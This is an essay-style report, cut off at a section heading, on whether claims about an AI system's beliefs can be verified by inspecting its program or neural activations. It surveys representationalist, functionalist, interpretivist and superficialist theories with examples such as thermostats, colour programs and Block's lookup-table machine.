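# Can claims about an AI system's beliefs and other mental states be verified by inspecting its computations?

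## The question and the descriptions an inspector can read

People often describe computer systems in mental terms. They say that a chess program "thinks" it should get its queen out early, or that a language model "believes" that Paris is in France. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether such descriptions are ever literally true of a machine. Part of that argument is about whether someone could verify such a description by examining the machine's program, or the numbers inside it while it runs.

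In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described a case in which an engineer has the complete listing of a program. She can simulate the program together with its environment and find out everything it will do "without having to deal with any concept of belief". More simulation won't tell her whether the program believes anything, since she can already predict every output. McCarthy thought people often still have good reason to attribute beliefs to such a program, but his reasons mostly concern limits on what people can observe, compute or take in, and the engineer has none of those limits. She lacks a rule for deciding, from facts about the program, whether it has beliefs.

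### What an attribution claims

An attribution is a claim that a system is in a certain mental state, for example "the robot believes that the door is open". The content of the state is what it is about, or what would have to be so for it to be true. In this example, the content is that the door is open. The attitude is the robot's relation to that content, in this case belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2002) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition (roughly, whatever a declarative sentence expresses). Philosophers call states of this form propositional attitudes. The content and the attitude can vary independently. For example, the lecture slides of Brachman and Levesque (2005), *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, describe "John knows that ..." and "John fears that ..." as having the "same content,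 different attitude".

An inspector has to identify both the content of a mental state and the system's attitude toward that content. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. That finding fits *kill humans* and *don't kill humans* equally well, so the inspector doesn't yet know the content. Suppose she does know the content, for example that lenders often deny loans to members of a certain group. The system might believe that lenders do this, or it might have this as a goal, and anyone worried about the system's decisions will want to know which.

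The attitudes at issue here are belief, desire and intention. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) briefly defines believing something as regarding it as true. To desire something is to want it to be so, and to intend it is to be set on doing it. All three are intentional states, which means that they are about something, not that they are deliberate (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Propositional Attitudes*). Whether a machine has conscious experience is a separate question. Chalmers expects it to be harder to get from computational facts to consciousness than to propositional attitudes, and this report discusses consciousness only where a theory of belief requires it.

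### What the inspector has in hand

A computational description describes a system in terms of its program, data, states or numbers, and leaves out the physical material. These descriptions differ a good deal in how much they show about the system.

Source code is the most familiar description an inspector can read. Brachman and Levesque give a toy program in the programming language Prolog that prints the colours of things. The line `printColour(grass) :- !, write("It's green.").` makes the computer print "It's green." in response to a query about grass. Similar lines cover snow (white) and the sky (yellow, an error they later use to illustrate debugging). For everything else, the program prints "Beats me."

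Their second program does the same job by consulting a database, a store of separate items. The entries include `colour(snow,white)` and `madeof(grass,vegetation)`, and a rule gives each thing the colour of its material. The two programs print the same words when queried about snow, grass and sky, but when queried about vegetation, the first prints "Beats me." and the second prints "It's green."

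The run-time state is what the program's memory holds at a given moment. It changes at every step, unlike the listing, which stays the same from run to run. Partway through the query about grass, for example, the second program has the value *grass* for the variable X and *vegetation* for the variable Z, while Y, the colour, has no value yet.

A state table lists a machine's possible states and gives, for each state and input, the next state and the output. McCarthy's example of a very simple believer is a thermostat, whose next state depends only on the temperature, so its table is short:

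| Temperature, compared with the setting | State | Signal to the furnace | Belief McCarthy assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A degree or more below | 1 | Turn on | "The room is too cold" |
| Within a degree either way | 2 | None | "The room is OK" |
| A degree or more above | 3 | Turn off | "The room is too hot" |

The first three columns describe the machine. The fourth is an interpretation, and an engineer could build and repair the thermostat without it.

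A neural network has numbers where the other systems have instructions. For example, a single unit with two inputs might multiply the first by 2 and the second by −1, add the results, and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The numbers 2 and −1 are its weights, which training sets. For inputs of 3 and 1 it outputs 5, and for inputs of 1 and 4 it outputs 0. These outputs are called activations, and they depend on the particular inputs.

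The interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a neural network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the contents of the program's memory. Chalmers makes a corresponding distinction between standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, and judgements being made now. In a network, standing beliefs would be in the weights and current judgements in the activations.

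A compiled program began as source code, in which a programmer named the variables. Training produces a neural network's weights directly, and, as Olah says in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". The inspector has no such names to guide her, so she has to work out which groups of numbers belong together before she can ask what any of them stands for.

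A language model is a large network that turns text into a probability for each possible next word. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned list of numbers for every token, its embedding, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer performs an attention step, which brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and then a feed-forward step, which transforms the result. The layer adds the output of each step to the list it received. These running lists are among the activations that an inspector can read. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final position by one more table of weights,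 which yields a score $s_w$ for every token $w$ in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

The software then picks a token, usually at random according to these probabilities, and converts the token's number back into text. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), token 1998 becomes "sleeps". The software adds the new token to the text and repeats the process.

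Chalmers estimates that the running list for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, has over 10,000 numbers per token, though the exact figure is proprietary. If the model believes that Paris is in France, and if that belief has a particular location, it is somewhere in numbers like these.

### What "verify" could mean

Someone who asks to verify an attribution might want to deduce it. McCarthy writes $B(s,p)$ for the claim that a machine in state $s$ believes the sentence $p$. For the thermostat, the fourth column of the table gives $B$. That column and the fact that the thermostat is in state 1 logically imply that it believes the room is too cold.

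The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on the column being right, and that doesn't follow from the other three columns. McCarthy thought one could write down such a $B$ for a particular machine of known structure, but he thought it impossible to give a general definition in this form that would take any machine in any world and return its beliefs. So deducing a belief from a program always requires a premise about what counts as believing, which has to be defended separately.

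A more modest aim is to find evidence that makes the attribution more probable. An observation does this if it is more likely when the attribution is true than when it is false. McCarthy compares this to solving a cryptogram. The solver guesses at the cipher until a guess turns the text into a plausible message. He never proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short.

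The comparison is more encouraging for large systems than for small ones. A thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, and McCarthy offers a second reading of it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He admits that it isn't clear which reading is better. The comparison also has a weakness that applies to systems of any size, because someone solving a cryptogram normally knows that there is a message to find, while an inspector of a language model can't assume that.

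An inspector can also refute an attribution, that is, show that it is false. Going through all three states of McCarthy's thermostat shows that a belief about who won the battle of Waterloo would explain nothing the thermostat does, so the inspector can conclude that it has no such belief. This conclusion too needs a premise, that one should attribute no more beliefs than the behaviour and the changes of state call for. McCarthy adopts it partly to avoid attributing any beliefs to stones. Similarly, a reader of the first colour program can rule out a belief that grass consists of vegetation, because vegetation appears nowhere in the program and makes no difference to anything it prints.

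Both refutations work because the inspector can examine the whole system. Nobody can examine every state of a large neural network, so an inspector who searches its activations for a belief and finds nothing may have searched for the wrong pattern.

### Why look inside at all

Behavioural evidence is easier to collect, and it has some value. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of language models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment came out. They used some of a model's answers on a case to estimate a single number, which they interpret as its degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the answers they had held back. The predictions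 put the held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones.

That is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what these models do. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether being predictable in this way is enough for a model to have beliefs. Someone who thinks belief also requires a certain kind of internal state will want evidence of that state.

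There are also more practical reasons to distrust outputs. The two colour programs print the same words about grass, though only one works the answer out from stored facts. Brachman and Levesque warn that talk of beliefs can fool users into thinking a system knows more than it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A change in the surrounding text also easily changes what they appear to believe. A model that writes "the door is open" might be reporting, or it might be continuing a story in which the door is open.

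Humans can fake too, and there is little anyone can do about it. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Chalmers discusses, posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes and desires from complete physical information about him. Lewis added that this was not a real-life task, since nobody has that information about anybody's brain. Chalmers replies that something close to it is available for an AI system: the weights, the activations on any input, and what the system would do if conditions were different. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes a degree of access and control that biological systems do not allow. Outsiders get this access only if the developer publishes the weights or lets them in. Even developers, who already have access, in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms their systems have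 learned, according to the same paper.

Even an inspector with full access faces three obstacles. First, systems with quite different insides may be in the same mental state, a possibility called multiple realisability. Ned Block's *What is functionalism* gives the example of a machine-table state that can be an arrangement of gears in one device and of electronics in another. Second, a system may act just as if it had a certain belief while no distinct item inside it carries that content. Third, the concept of belief has what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, meaning that however carefully people define it, cases will turn up that the definition does not decide.

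## Deciding what would make the attribution true

McCarthy's engineer had the whole program but no rule for inferring facts about belief from facts about the program. Theories of belief supply such rules, but they differ over which facts matter. Suppose a delivery robot rolls towards a doorway and someone says it believes the door is open. One philosopher would look for a sentence in its memory, another would look for a state with certain causes and effects, and a third would watch what it does next. The inspector has to choose a theory before she starts, because a finding that refutes the attribution on one theory can be irrelevant on another.

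### A sentence in the belief box

Representationalists say that believing something means having an internal representation with that content and using it as beliefs are used. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who did most to develop the view, thought these representations are sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code with a vocabulary and a grammar. Philosophers often picture attitudes such as belief and desire as boxes. A robot that believes the door is open has a sentence with that meaning in its belief box, and a robot that wants the door open has the same sentence in its desire box. The boxes stand for ways of using a sentence, so they needn't be separate places in memory. A sentence is in the belief box if the system draws conclusions from it and relies on it in planning.

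The view's main attraction is that it explains how a mechanism could think sensibly. A mechanism can react directly only to a sentence's form, not its meaning. But given "if the door is open, the cat is out" and "the door is open", a program can write down "the cat is out" just by matching strings of characters, and the result will be true if the premises are. Fodor also pointed out that anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can think that the cat chased the dog, as one would expect if both thoughts are sentences with the same parts.

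If this is right, the inspector's job is to find an item that means *the door is open* and check that the robot uses it as a belief. Doing both would verify the attribution about as well as anyone could ask. On the strictest version of the view, she could also refute the attribution by decoding everything in memory and finding no such item. The easiest system to inspect would be the kind McCarthy proposed in 1959, which stores sentences of a logical language, makes inferences from them, and does whatever it concludes will advance its goals.

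Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, doubts that a theory of which sentences a system stores would be a theory of belief. He discusses CYC, Douglas Lenat's collection of millions of hand-coded propositions with an inference program attached. Believers can, on the whole, recombine their concepts freely. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is kind can also think that Ann is kind. Dennett suspects that systems like CYC can't do this even approximately. This is an odd objection, since Fodor posited inner sentences partly to explain free recombination. It is perhaps stronger as a point about use, because drawing on a new combination of words whenever it matters is much harder than storing it.

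### The right causes and effects

Functionalists drop the requirement that a belief have the form of a sentence. For them, the belief that the door is open is whatever state has the causes and effects typical of that belief. Seeing an open door tends to produce it, and together with a desire to leave the room it tends to produce movement towards the door. (They disagree about whether the belief is the role itself or the state that fills it.)

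One reason to define beliefs this way is that single beliefs don't correspond to single pieces of behaviour. In McCarthy's example, a person may think someone is thick-headed but be too polite to say so. Even descriptions of behaviour tend to assume mental states. Block notes that the same motions might be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. McCarthy thinks a behaviourist would get nowhere trying to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through its outputs. The behaviourist would instead have to posit a memory, an arithmetic unit, a control structure and input and output devices all at once, then compare the whole scheme's predictions with experiment. Functionalists similarly treat beliefs, desires and perceptions as states that can only be defined together.

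Here a program listing is very informative because it contains the causal structure. Suppose the robot's camera software sets a variable to 1 when the door is open, and the route planner reads that variable before choosing a path. The inspector can set it to 1 by hand while the door is shut. If the robot then drives into the door, she has good evidence that the variable plays part of the causal role of a belief.

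A person who believes that the door is open will also say so if asked, will be surprised to bump into it, and may infer that the cat has got out. The robot's variable might have none of these effects. Nobody has a complete list of the causes and effects that a belief must have, so the inspector can establish which of them a state has and still be unsure whether they are enough to make it a belief.

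### The best interpretation

According to Dennett, people predict each other by assuming that the other person is roughly rational, working out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and expecting her to act accordingly. He calls this the intentional stance. When a prediction fails, they revise the beliefs and desires they attributed to her. If a professor says something surprising about her keys while they lie in front of her, her listener concludes that she hasn't seen them. On Dennett's view, a system's beliefs are the ones an ideal observer would attribute to it after completing this process with all the evidence. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretivism.

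Its best support is that the method works, and that attempts to be more exact tend to fail. Dennett's example is Pierre, a character invented by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Pierre grows up in France hearing that "Londres" is pretty. He later moves to an ugly part of London and concludes that "London" is not pretty, without realising that the two names refer to the same city. Everybody who has heard the story knows what state Pierre is in, but any list of the propositions he believes seems to contradict something else one wants to say about him. Dennett thinks there is no right list, because talk of propositional attitudes is "a hugely idealized oversimplification" of what goes on in people's heads.

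Dennett is an interpretivist, but he accepts evidence from inspecting the brain because he doesn't think it matters much whether evidence is found inside or outside the skin. If a scrap of paper in someone's pocket mentions a carton of cigarettes, that is evidence about what she intends to buy, and a shopping list in her brain would be evidence in the same way if neuroscientists could read it. He imagines a woman, Eve, who reports that she suddenly realised she was not alone in the house. Investigators might find a brain event at that moment with roughly the content "Who's there?", which would confirm her report. They might instead find a video of her humming contentedly with a steady heart rate, which would count against it.

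So an internal record that the door is open would be like a note in the robot's pocket. It would make it more likely that the robot believes the door is open, but the inspector would still have to weigh it against everything else the robot does, and she might decide that it is out of date.

The computer scientist Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, arrived at a similar view from the practice of AI research. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including its circuits, logic and program, and they can use each description without the ones below it. Newell proposed another level above the program, at which an agent has only a body that can act, goals and knowledge. The agent follows one law, the principle of rationality: if it knows that an action leads to one of its goals, it will select that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can attribute to the agent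 so that its behaviour follows from this principle. He did not require this knowledge to be certain, and he acknowledged that philosophers would call it belief.

He denied that knowledge in this sense is a data structure. Many facts about a chess position could matter to a good player, such as whether the queen can take the pawn, and whether it could do so if the bishop moved or after the rook had gone. An observer can't put a limit on these facts from outside, so a table of everything the player knows would have to be infinite. The player actually has a finite structure and processes that derive facts from it as they become relevant. Brachman and Levesque's second colour program does this on a tiny scale when it works out the colour of grass.

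For an agent that stores the logical sentences $L_1, \dots, L_n$, Newell attributes all their consequences:

$$K = \{\,p : L_1 \wedge \dots \wedge L_n \text{ logically implies } p\,\}$$

An obvious objection is that nobody knows everything that follows from a set of axioms. Newell agreed, and said the knowledge level is an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of numbers, but poor for predicting what someone knows after a brief look at some new axioms. Sometimes it gives no prediction. In Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a princess must direct her lover to one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a beautiful rival behind the other. A complete account of what she knows would not show which door she chose.

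On this view, the inspector would be wrong to conclude that the colour program doesn't know the colour of grass just because no entry records it. She has to work out what the data and the processes together make available. Newell also thought that the knowledge level really exists, and that his hypothesis about it could turn out to be "dead wrong". So she can also check how much of a system's behaviour the principle of rationality predicts.

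### Belief on the surface

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that belief depends entirely on facts near the surface, as most people think personality does. To be an extravert is just to tend to act, feel and think as extraverts do. Extraverts' brains give them these tendencies, but anything with the same tendencies would be equally extraverted, whatever was inside it. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to say so when asked, feels revolted at the sight of them, and thinks less of a friend's taste for wearing them. She refuses to wear them herself, though she might do so to put off an unwanted suitor. According to Schwitzgebel, her belief consists entirely in robustly having this pattern of tendencies.

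He first defends the view by appeal to intuition. He describes an alien whose insides are as different as possible from a human's. When it sees plaid dungarees advertised on the internet, it recoils and exclaims in its own language, and it would never buy a pair except as a joke. He suggests that most people would say the alien believes the dungarees are hideous. He then describes a creature with a human architecture but none of these tendencies. It seems wrong to say that this creature believes they are hideous.

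Schwitzgebel defends his view on pragmatic grounds, arguing that people care about beliefs because they care about what others will do, feel and infer. Suppose philosophers reserved "belief" for people with the usual architecture, so that Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous while Jordan, whose architecture is unusual, merely "schmelieves" it. Everyone would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and that word would be more useful than "believes" or "schmelieves". Schwitzgebel allows that people care about architecture to the extent that it supports these tendencies. Most of an inspector's work is studying architecture for that reason, since she can't test the robot in every situation but may be able to learn from its program what it would do in the rest.

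The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that defining belief by tendencies is unscientific. As Schwitzgebel reports their argument, a proper science of belief has to examine the architecture that underlies it and describe belief in those terms. He replies that this would produce a science of humans, or of mammals, and that a general account of belief shouldn't rest on the details of one kind of creature when people are already asking whether AI systems have beliefs. He adds that personality psychology is no less scientific for describing only tendencies. His reply works well against theories that require brain-like machinery, but less well against a requirement that an alien or a computer could also meet, such as storing what it learns in a form it can use for many purposes.

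Part of the disagreement is about what sort of word "belief" is, which nobody can settle by inspecting one robot. Dennett, who accepted the label "superficialism" from his critic Georges Rey, compares water with dust. Scientists could discover what water is, because the word names a natural kind, but they could never discover that dust is really something else, because "dust" covers anything that looks and behaves like dust. If "belief" is like "water", scientists might find the architecture that all true believers share, and a robot without it would only resemble a believer. Rey thinks the words of everyday psychology are like "water", while Dennett thinks many of them are meant to name natural kinds but don't.

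On either superficialist's view, a program matters as evidence of what the system would do. Schwitzgebel also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as feeling revolted, so an inspector who accepts his version can't fully verify a robot's belief unless she can also find out whether the robot is conscious. He doesn't strongly object to others defending a version that counts only behaviour.

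### McCarthy's test for a whole set of beliefs

Like Dennett, McCarthy attributed beliefs because doing so is useful, but he also wanted criteria that someone could apply to the states of a particular machine. He distinguished whether an attribution is legitimate from whether it is useful, two questions that people often confuse. An attribution is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or repair or improve it.

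McCarthy thinks it is legitimate, though hardly useful, to attribute to a thermostat three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that he insists on the example partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy. The thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to our language. Complexity does not decide whether a system can be said to have beliefs, since a car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet it is hard to attribute any beliefs to a car.

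The attributions become useful with larger systems. When a time-sharing computer, which divides its time among many users, won't run someone's program, a technician might ask whether the system believes that the user has just had a turn or that he has used up his quota. She can often test these hypotheses while understanding little of the system's internal workings. When the heating in McCarthy's house made the upstairs too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat had the mistaken belief; the downstairs controller had "tried" to stop the flow of water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck.

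McCarthy thought that some mental terms, such as "deliberate action", have a definite meaning only within a simplified theory, which he called an approximate theory. A machine's output is deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To assess that, one has to change the intentions and keep everything else fixed, which is easy in a theory whose quantities vary separately. Suppose that in such a theory $u = f(x,y,z)$, with $f(1,1,1)=3$ and $f(2,1,1)=5$. When $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all 1, it is true in the theory that $u$ would be 5 if $x$ were 2. In the real world, someone could object that $y$ would also be different if $x$ were 2. Two ski instructors can still agree, after watching a film of a pupil falling, that he would have stayed upright if he had bent his knees, because they share a theory of skiing in which knees and weight can be adjusted separately.

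A program listing may offer no way to change one belief or intention without changing others. That doesn't prove that the machine has no beliefs or intentions. McCarthy warned that a useful concept "may seem to vanish if examined too closely". The case for the approximate theory depends on how well it fits the machine's behaviour as a whole.

His other device is the second-order structural definition. The predicate $B(s,p)$ from the previous section assigns beliefs to the states of one machine. McCarthy adds a second predicate, $\beta(W,M,B)$, which means that $B$ is a good account of what machine $M$ believes in world $W$. "Good" here doesn't mean that the beliefs are true. It means that the account meets conditions like these:

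- The beliefs include the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They change in a reasonable way. New ones follow from old ones, or arrive as messages or observations.
- They are as consistent as possible.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- It believes what it asserts, unless lying serves one of its goals.
- Where appropriate, it has beliefs about itself, such as that it doesn't know how to get to Boston.
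- There are no more beliefs than it takes to account for the behaviour and the changes of state.

With these conditions, someone could check a program listing for beliefs. She proposes a $B$, which assigns a set of sentences to every state, then follows the program from state to state to see whether the sets change as the conditions require. Suppose she reads the thermostat as believing that the room is too hot when it is too cold, and too cold when it is too hot. On this reading, the thermostat turns on the heat while believing that the room is too hot, which makes no sense if it wants the room to be OK. Giving it the goal that the room should not be OK would explain both signals, but not why it does nothing when it believes that the room is OK. The reading also fails the condition on observation, because a cold room keeps producing the belief that it is hot.

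She needed to know about the room to say that. A listing shows that a certain input leads to state 1, but not that the input comes from a thermometer in a cold room, which is why the definition includes $W$.

Several accounts may pass. McCarthy therefore says that the machine believes $p$ in state $s$ only if all the reasonably good accounts agree on it:

$$M \text{ believes } p \text{ in } s \iff \forall B\,\big(\beta(W,M,B) \rightarrow B(s,p)\big)$$

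The formula also needs the condition that at least one good account exists. Otherwise, a stone would count as believing everything if no account of it were good.

This is the most explicit procedure that any of these theories offers an inspector, but its weakness is that the conditions are vague. McCarthy knew that they would be useless if very different sets of beliefs could all satisfy them. He thought this probably wouldn't happen with systems of practical interest, because otherwise people would notice irresolvable ambiguities in what they say about their acquaintances. That offers some reassurance about humans, but less about a neural network, which may be organised very differently. The conditions can be tested on programs that store sentences and reason with them. McCarthy says it would be embarrassing if the conditions favoured an entirely different set of beliefs over the sentences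 that the programmer had put in.

### A machine that answers from a table

Interpretivists and superficialists both give great weight to behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block used an imaginary machine to argue that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently.

The programmers of Block's imagined machine write and store every sensible conversation up to a certain length, say an hour. When a person types an opening remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person replies, it finds one that begins with all three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Its side of the conversation is as good as its programmers could make it. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and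 that any intelligence it shows is the programmers'.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to belief. If asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the machine prints "In Paris". If asked whether a visitor would need to speak French, it prints something sensible again. It seems to have used a belief about Paris both times. An inspector who opens it finds a search routine and a great many strings. The words "Paris is in France" occur many times in these strings, but no single item about Paris contributes to both answers, and the machine makes no inferences. A representationalist or a functionalist would then withdraw the attribution. If they are right, inspection can refute a claim about belief even when no amount of conversation would cast doubt on it.

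It doesn't follow that inspection could confirm an attribution. Finding that a system isn't a lookup table rules out one bad explanation of its behaviour. Block did not claim that there is only one right way for an intelligent system to work, and his example doesn't help identify what the right ways have in common.

Some people object, correctly, that no such machine could exist. If a conversation is 100 words long and there are only ten sensible choices for each word, there are $10^{100}$ possible conversations, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. But this objection doesn't save a theory about what belief is. Schwitzgebel gives the example of a block of balsa wood that always reacts just like a person. Such a block is presumably physically impossible, yet a behaviourist has to say that it would have the person's beliefs.

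Another reply is that the problem lies in the machine's speech, and its processing is irrelevant. A man who woos someone by repeating lines that a friend whispers to him isn't really speaking for himself, and perhaps the machine isn't really answering. This seems right about the man. But a listener who can't hear the whispering can't tell that he isn't speaking for himself, so the reply again depends on where the words come from.

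A superficialist can also accept that the machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel doesn't have to, because he counts conscious tendencies as well as outward ones and can say that the machine has no feelings about Paris. Dennett may also be able to deny it beliefs, since he lets inner events count as evidence. Denying them is harder under Newell's definition and McCarthy's conditions. The principle of rationality would predict the machine's replies as well as it predicts a person's. McCarthy's conditions cover which beliefs go with which states but not how a state produces its output, so the machine would probably meet them.

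No language model is a complete table of this kind, because even a trillion weights could not store $10^{100}$ conversations. A model may still have memorised particular answers. The first colour program is a very small table, and a single query about vegetation is enough to show this. With a larger system, an inspector may need to look inside to tell which answers come from stored strings.

The table below uses the claim that the robot believes the door is open to show what an inspector could settle under each theory.

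| Theory | What makes the claim true | What inspection could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | The robot has an item meaning *the door is open* and uses it as a belief | Whether there is such an item and how the robot uses it; on a strict version, a complete search could refute the claim | What gives the item its meaning |
| Functional role | Some state has the causes and effects typical of the belief | Which causes and effects each state has | How many of them a belief needs |
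| Interpretivism | The best overall interpretation of the robot includes the belief | Further evidence for or against an interpretation | Cases in which no interpretation is clearly best |
| Knowledge level | Attributing the knowledge lets an observer work out the behaviour from the robot's goals | What the data and the processes together make available | How good the approximation has to be |
| Superficialism | The robot has the right tendencies to act and think and, on some versions, to feel | What the robot would do in situations nobody has tried | Whether it is conscious, where the theory requires that |
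| Second-order definition | Every good assignment of beliefs to the robot's states includes this one | Whether a proposed assignment meets the conditions, given facts about the surroundings | Whether the conditions are right, and whether very different assignments also pass |

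## One mental state, many implementations

Since the 1960s, many philosophers of mind have thought that a belief doesn't have to look the same inside every system that has it. Suppose an inspector finds the variable that makes one delivery robot treat a door as open, but finds no such variable in another manufacturer's robot that behaves the same way. If these philosophers are right, she can't conclude from this that the second robot has no belief about the door.

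### Putnam's robots

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, imagined a community of robots that speak English and know as little about their own insides as an ancient Greek knew about the nervous system. They call things red, and they learn to say "it looks red, but it isn't really red" when they have reason to think they are mistaken. After centuries of science they discover that something looks red to a robot whenever its "flip-flop 72" is on. (A flip-flop is a circuit that stays in one of two states until something switches it, so it can store one bit.)

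Some of the robot philosophers claim that seeing red is the same thing as having flip-flop 72 on. Others object that a robot can know that something looks red without having heard of flip-flops. This objection is weak because, as Putnam later pointed out in *The Nature of Mental States*, people can know that a stove is hot without knowing that molecules exist, even though temperature is molecular energy.

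A better objection is that the robots might be built differently. One might have a mechanical relay where another has flip-flop 72. If the relay had the same connections to what the robot sees, does and thinks, the two robots would have the same psychology, and "I have the sensation of red" would mean the same thing when either robot said it. Putnam put "sensation" in quotation marks because he was leaving open whether the robots were conscious. Hensel explains in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* that Putnam thought this question called for a decision rather than a discovery.

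By 1967 Putnam was using the same idea against the theory that mental states are brain states. Someone who thinks that pain is a physical-chemical state has to find one that mammals and octopuses can both be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He allowed that such a state might exist, because evolution might always arrive at the same chemistry for pain, just as it produced eyes with nearly identical structures in octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers every mental state, so a single exception would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that there was one, for example that hunger has a different chemistry in octopuses than in mammals.

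He proposed that pain is instead a functional state, which a machine table can specify. A machine table is a state table like the thermostat's, except that it gives probabilities for the next states and outputs. A robot and a person could have the same machine table.

People use the term "multiple realisability" for claims of quite different strength:

- The same program can run on different hardware. Putnam's example is a robot with a network of flip-flops that follows the same program as a human brain's network of neurons.
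- Different programs can compute the same function, which means that they give the same outputs for the same sequences of inputs. Their machine tables, written out in full, may look nothing alike.
- Systems that compute different functions can have states with the same psychological role. A guard robot that believes the door is open goes over and shuts it, while a delivery robot with the same belief drives through.

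The last of these claims caused trouble for Putnam's own theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, by 1988 he was arguing that systems in different computational states can share a mental state. If so, a mental state is not identical to a computational state, just as it is not identical to a brain state.

### Three programs that keep track of a door

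Programs can give the same answers while working very differently inside. For example, a switch in a door frame sends the same pulse whether the door opens or shuts. The door starts the day shut. A program receives the pulses and must print "open" or "shut" whenever someone types a query.

The bit program stores a 0 or a 1 and flips it at each pulse. The log program records the time of each pulse and, when queried, counts the recorded times and checks whether the total is odd. The table program stores a list of answers, one for each number of pulses up to four. It moves a pointer down one row at each pulse and, when queried, prints the word in the current row.

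| Program | State | State after another pulse | Answer to a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 0 | 1 | "shut" |
| Bit | 1 | 0 | "open" |
| Log | *n* times recorded | *n* + 1 times recorded | "open" if *n* is odd, "shut" if it is even |
| Table | Row 0 | Row 1 | "shut" |
| Table | Row 1 | Row 2 | "open" |
| Table | Row 2 | Row 3 | "shut" |
| Table | Row 3 | Row 4 | "open" |
| Table | Row 4 | No row left | "shut" |

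Suppose pulses arrive at 9:02, 9:15 and 9:40. The door is now open, and all three programs print "open". They would also have given matching answers at any earlier point that morning.

In the bit program, the inspector can point to the 1 that records the door as open. In the log program, no single entry carries that information. The entry for 9:02 was already there at 9:20, when the door was shut. The program determines the door's state from the number of entries, which it doesn't count until someone asks. In the table program, she will find the word "open" in row 3, but the programmer typed it there before the door had ever moved, and only the pointer's position has changed since.

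She can find out what the programs have in common by altering their memories by hand. Changing the bit from 1 to 0 makes the bit program print "shut" and get every later answer wrong. Deleting any one time from the log, or moving the pointer from row 3 back to row 2, has the same effect. Overwriting the word "open" in row 3 does less damage, because the table program will be right again after the next pulse.

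So an odd number of log entries does the same job as a 1 in the bit program, and so does a pointer on an odd row. Let $n$ be the number of entries, or the number of the row, and let $h(n)$ be the remainder when $n$ is divided by 2. Then

$$h(n+1) = 1 - h(n)$$

which is the bit program's rule for what to do at a pulse. Mathematicians call a mapping like $h$ a homomorphism. It ignores some of the differences between states but preserves the way they change. The computer scientist Jon Doyle (1991), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, suggested comparing minds like this. He treated a psychology as a formal theory that different things can realise, so that one person's psychology is a more detailed version of a general human one and maps onto it.

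An inspector who takes this approach looks for a way of grouping a system's states so that the groups behave as the belief should, rather than for a particular item. She needs some limit on which groupings to allow because, as Putnam remarked in passing, everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description.

The table program is a doubtful case. Putnam said that a robot with only a library of ready-made routines for a brain would not share our psychology, because it could never learn anything its programmer didn't know. He also said that having the same psychology is a matter of how systems would behave under the widest possible range of conditions. The table program matches the others for four pulses and has no answer after the fifth. (The log program will run out of memory one day too, but more memory would fix that, and nobody would have to work out any more answers.)

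### Identifying a belief one system at a time

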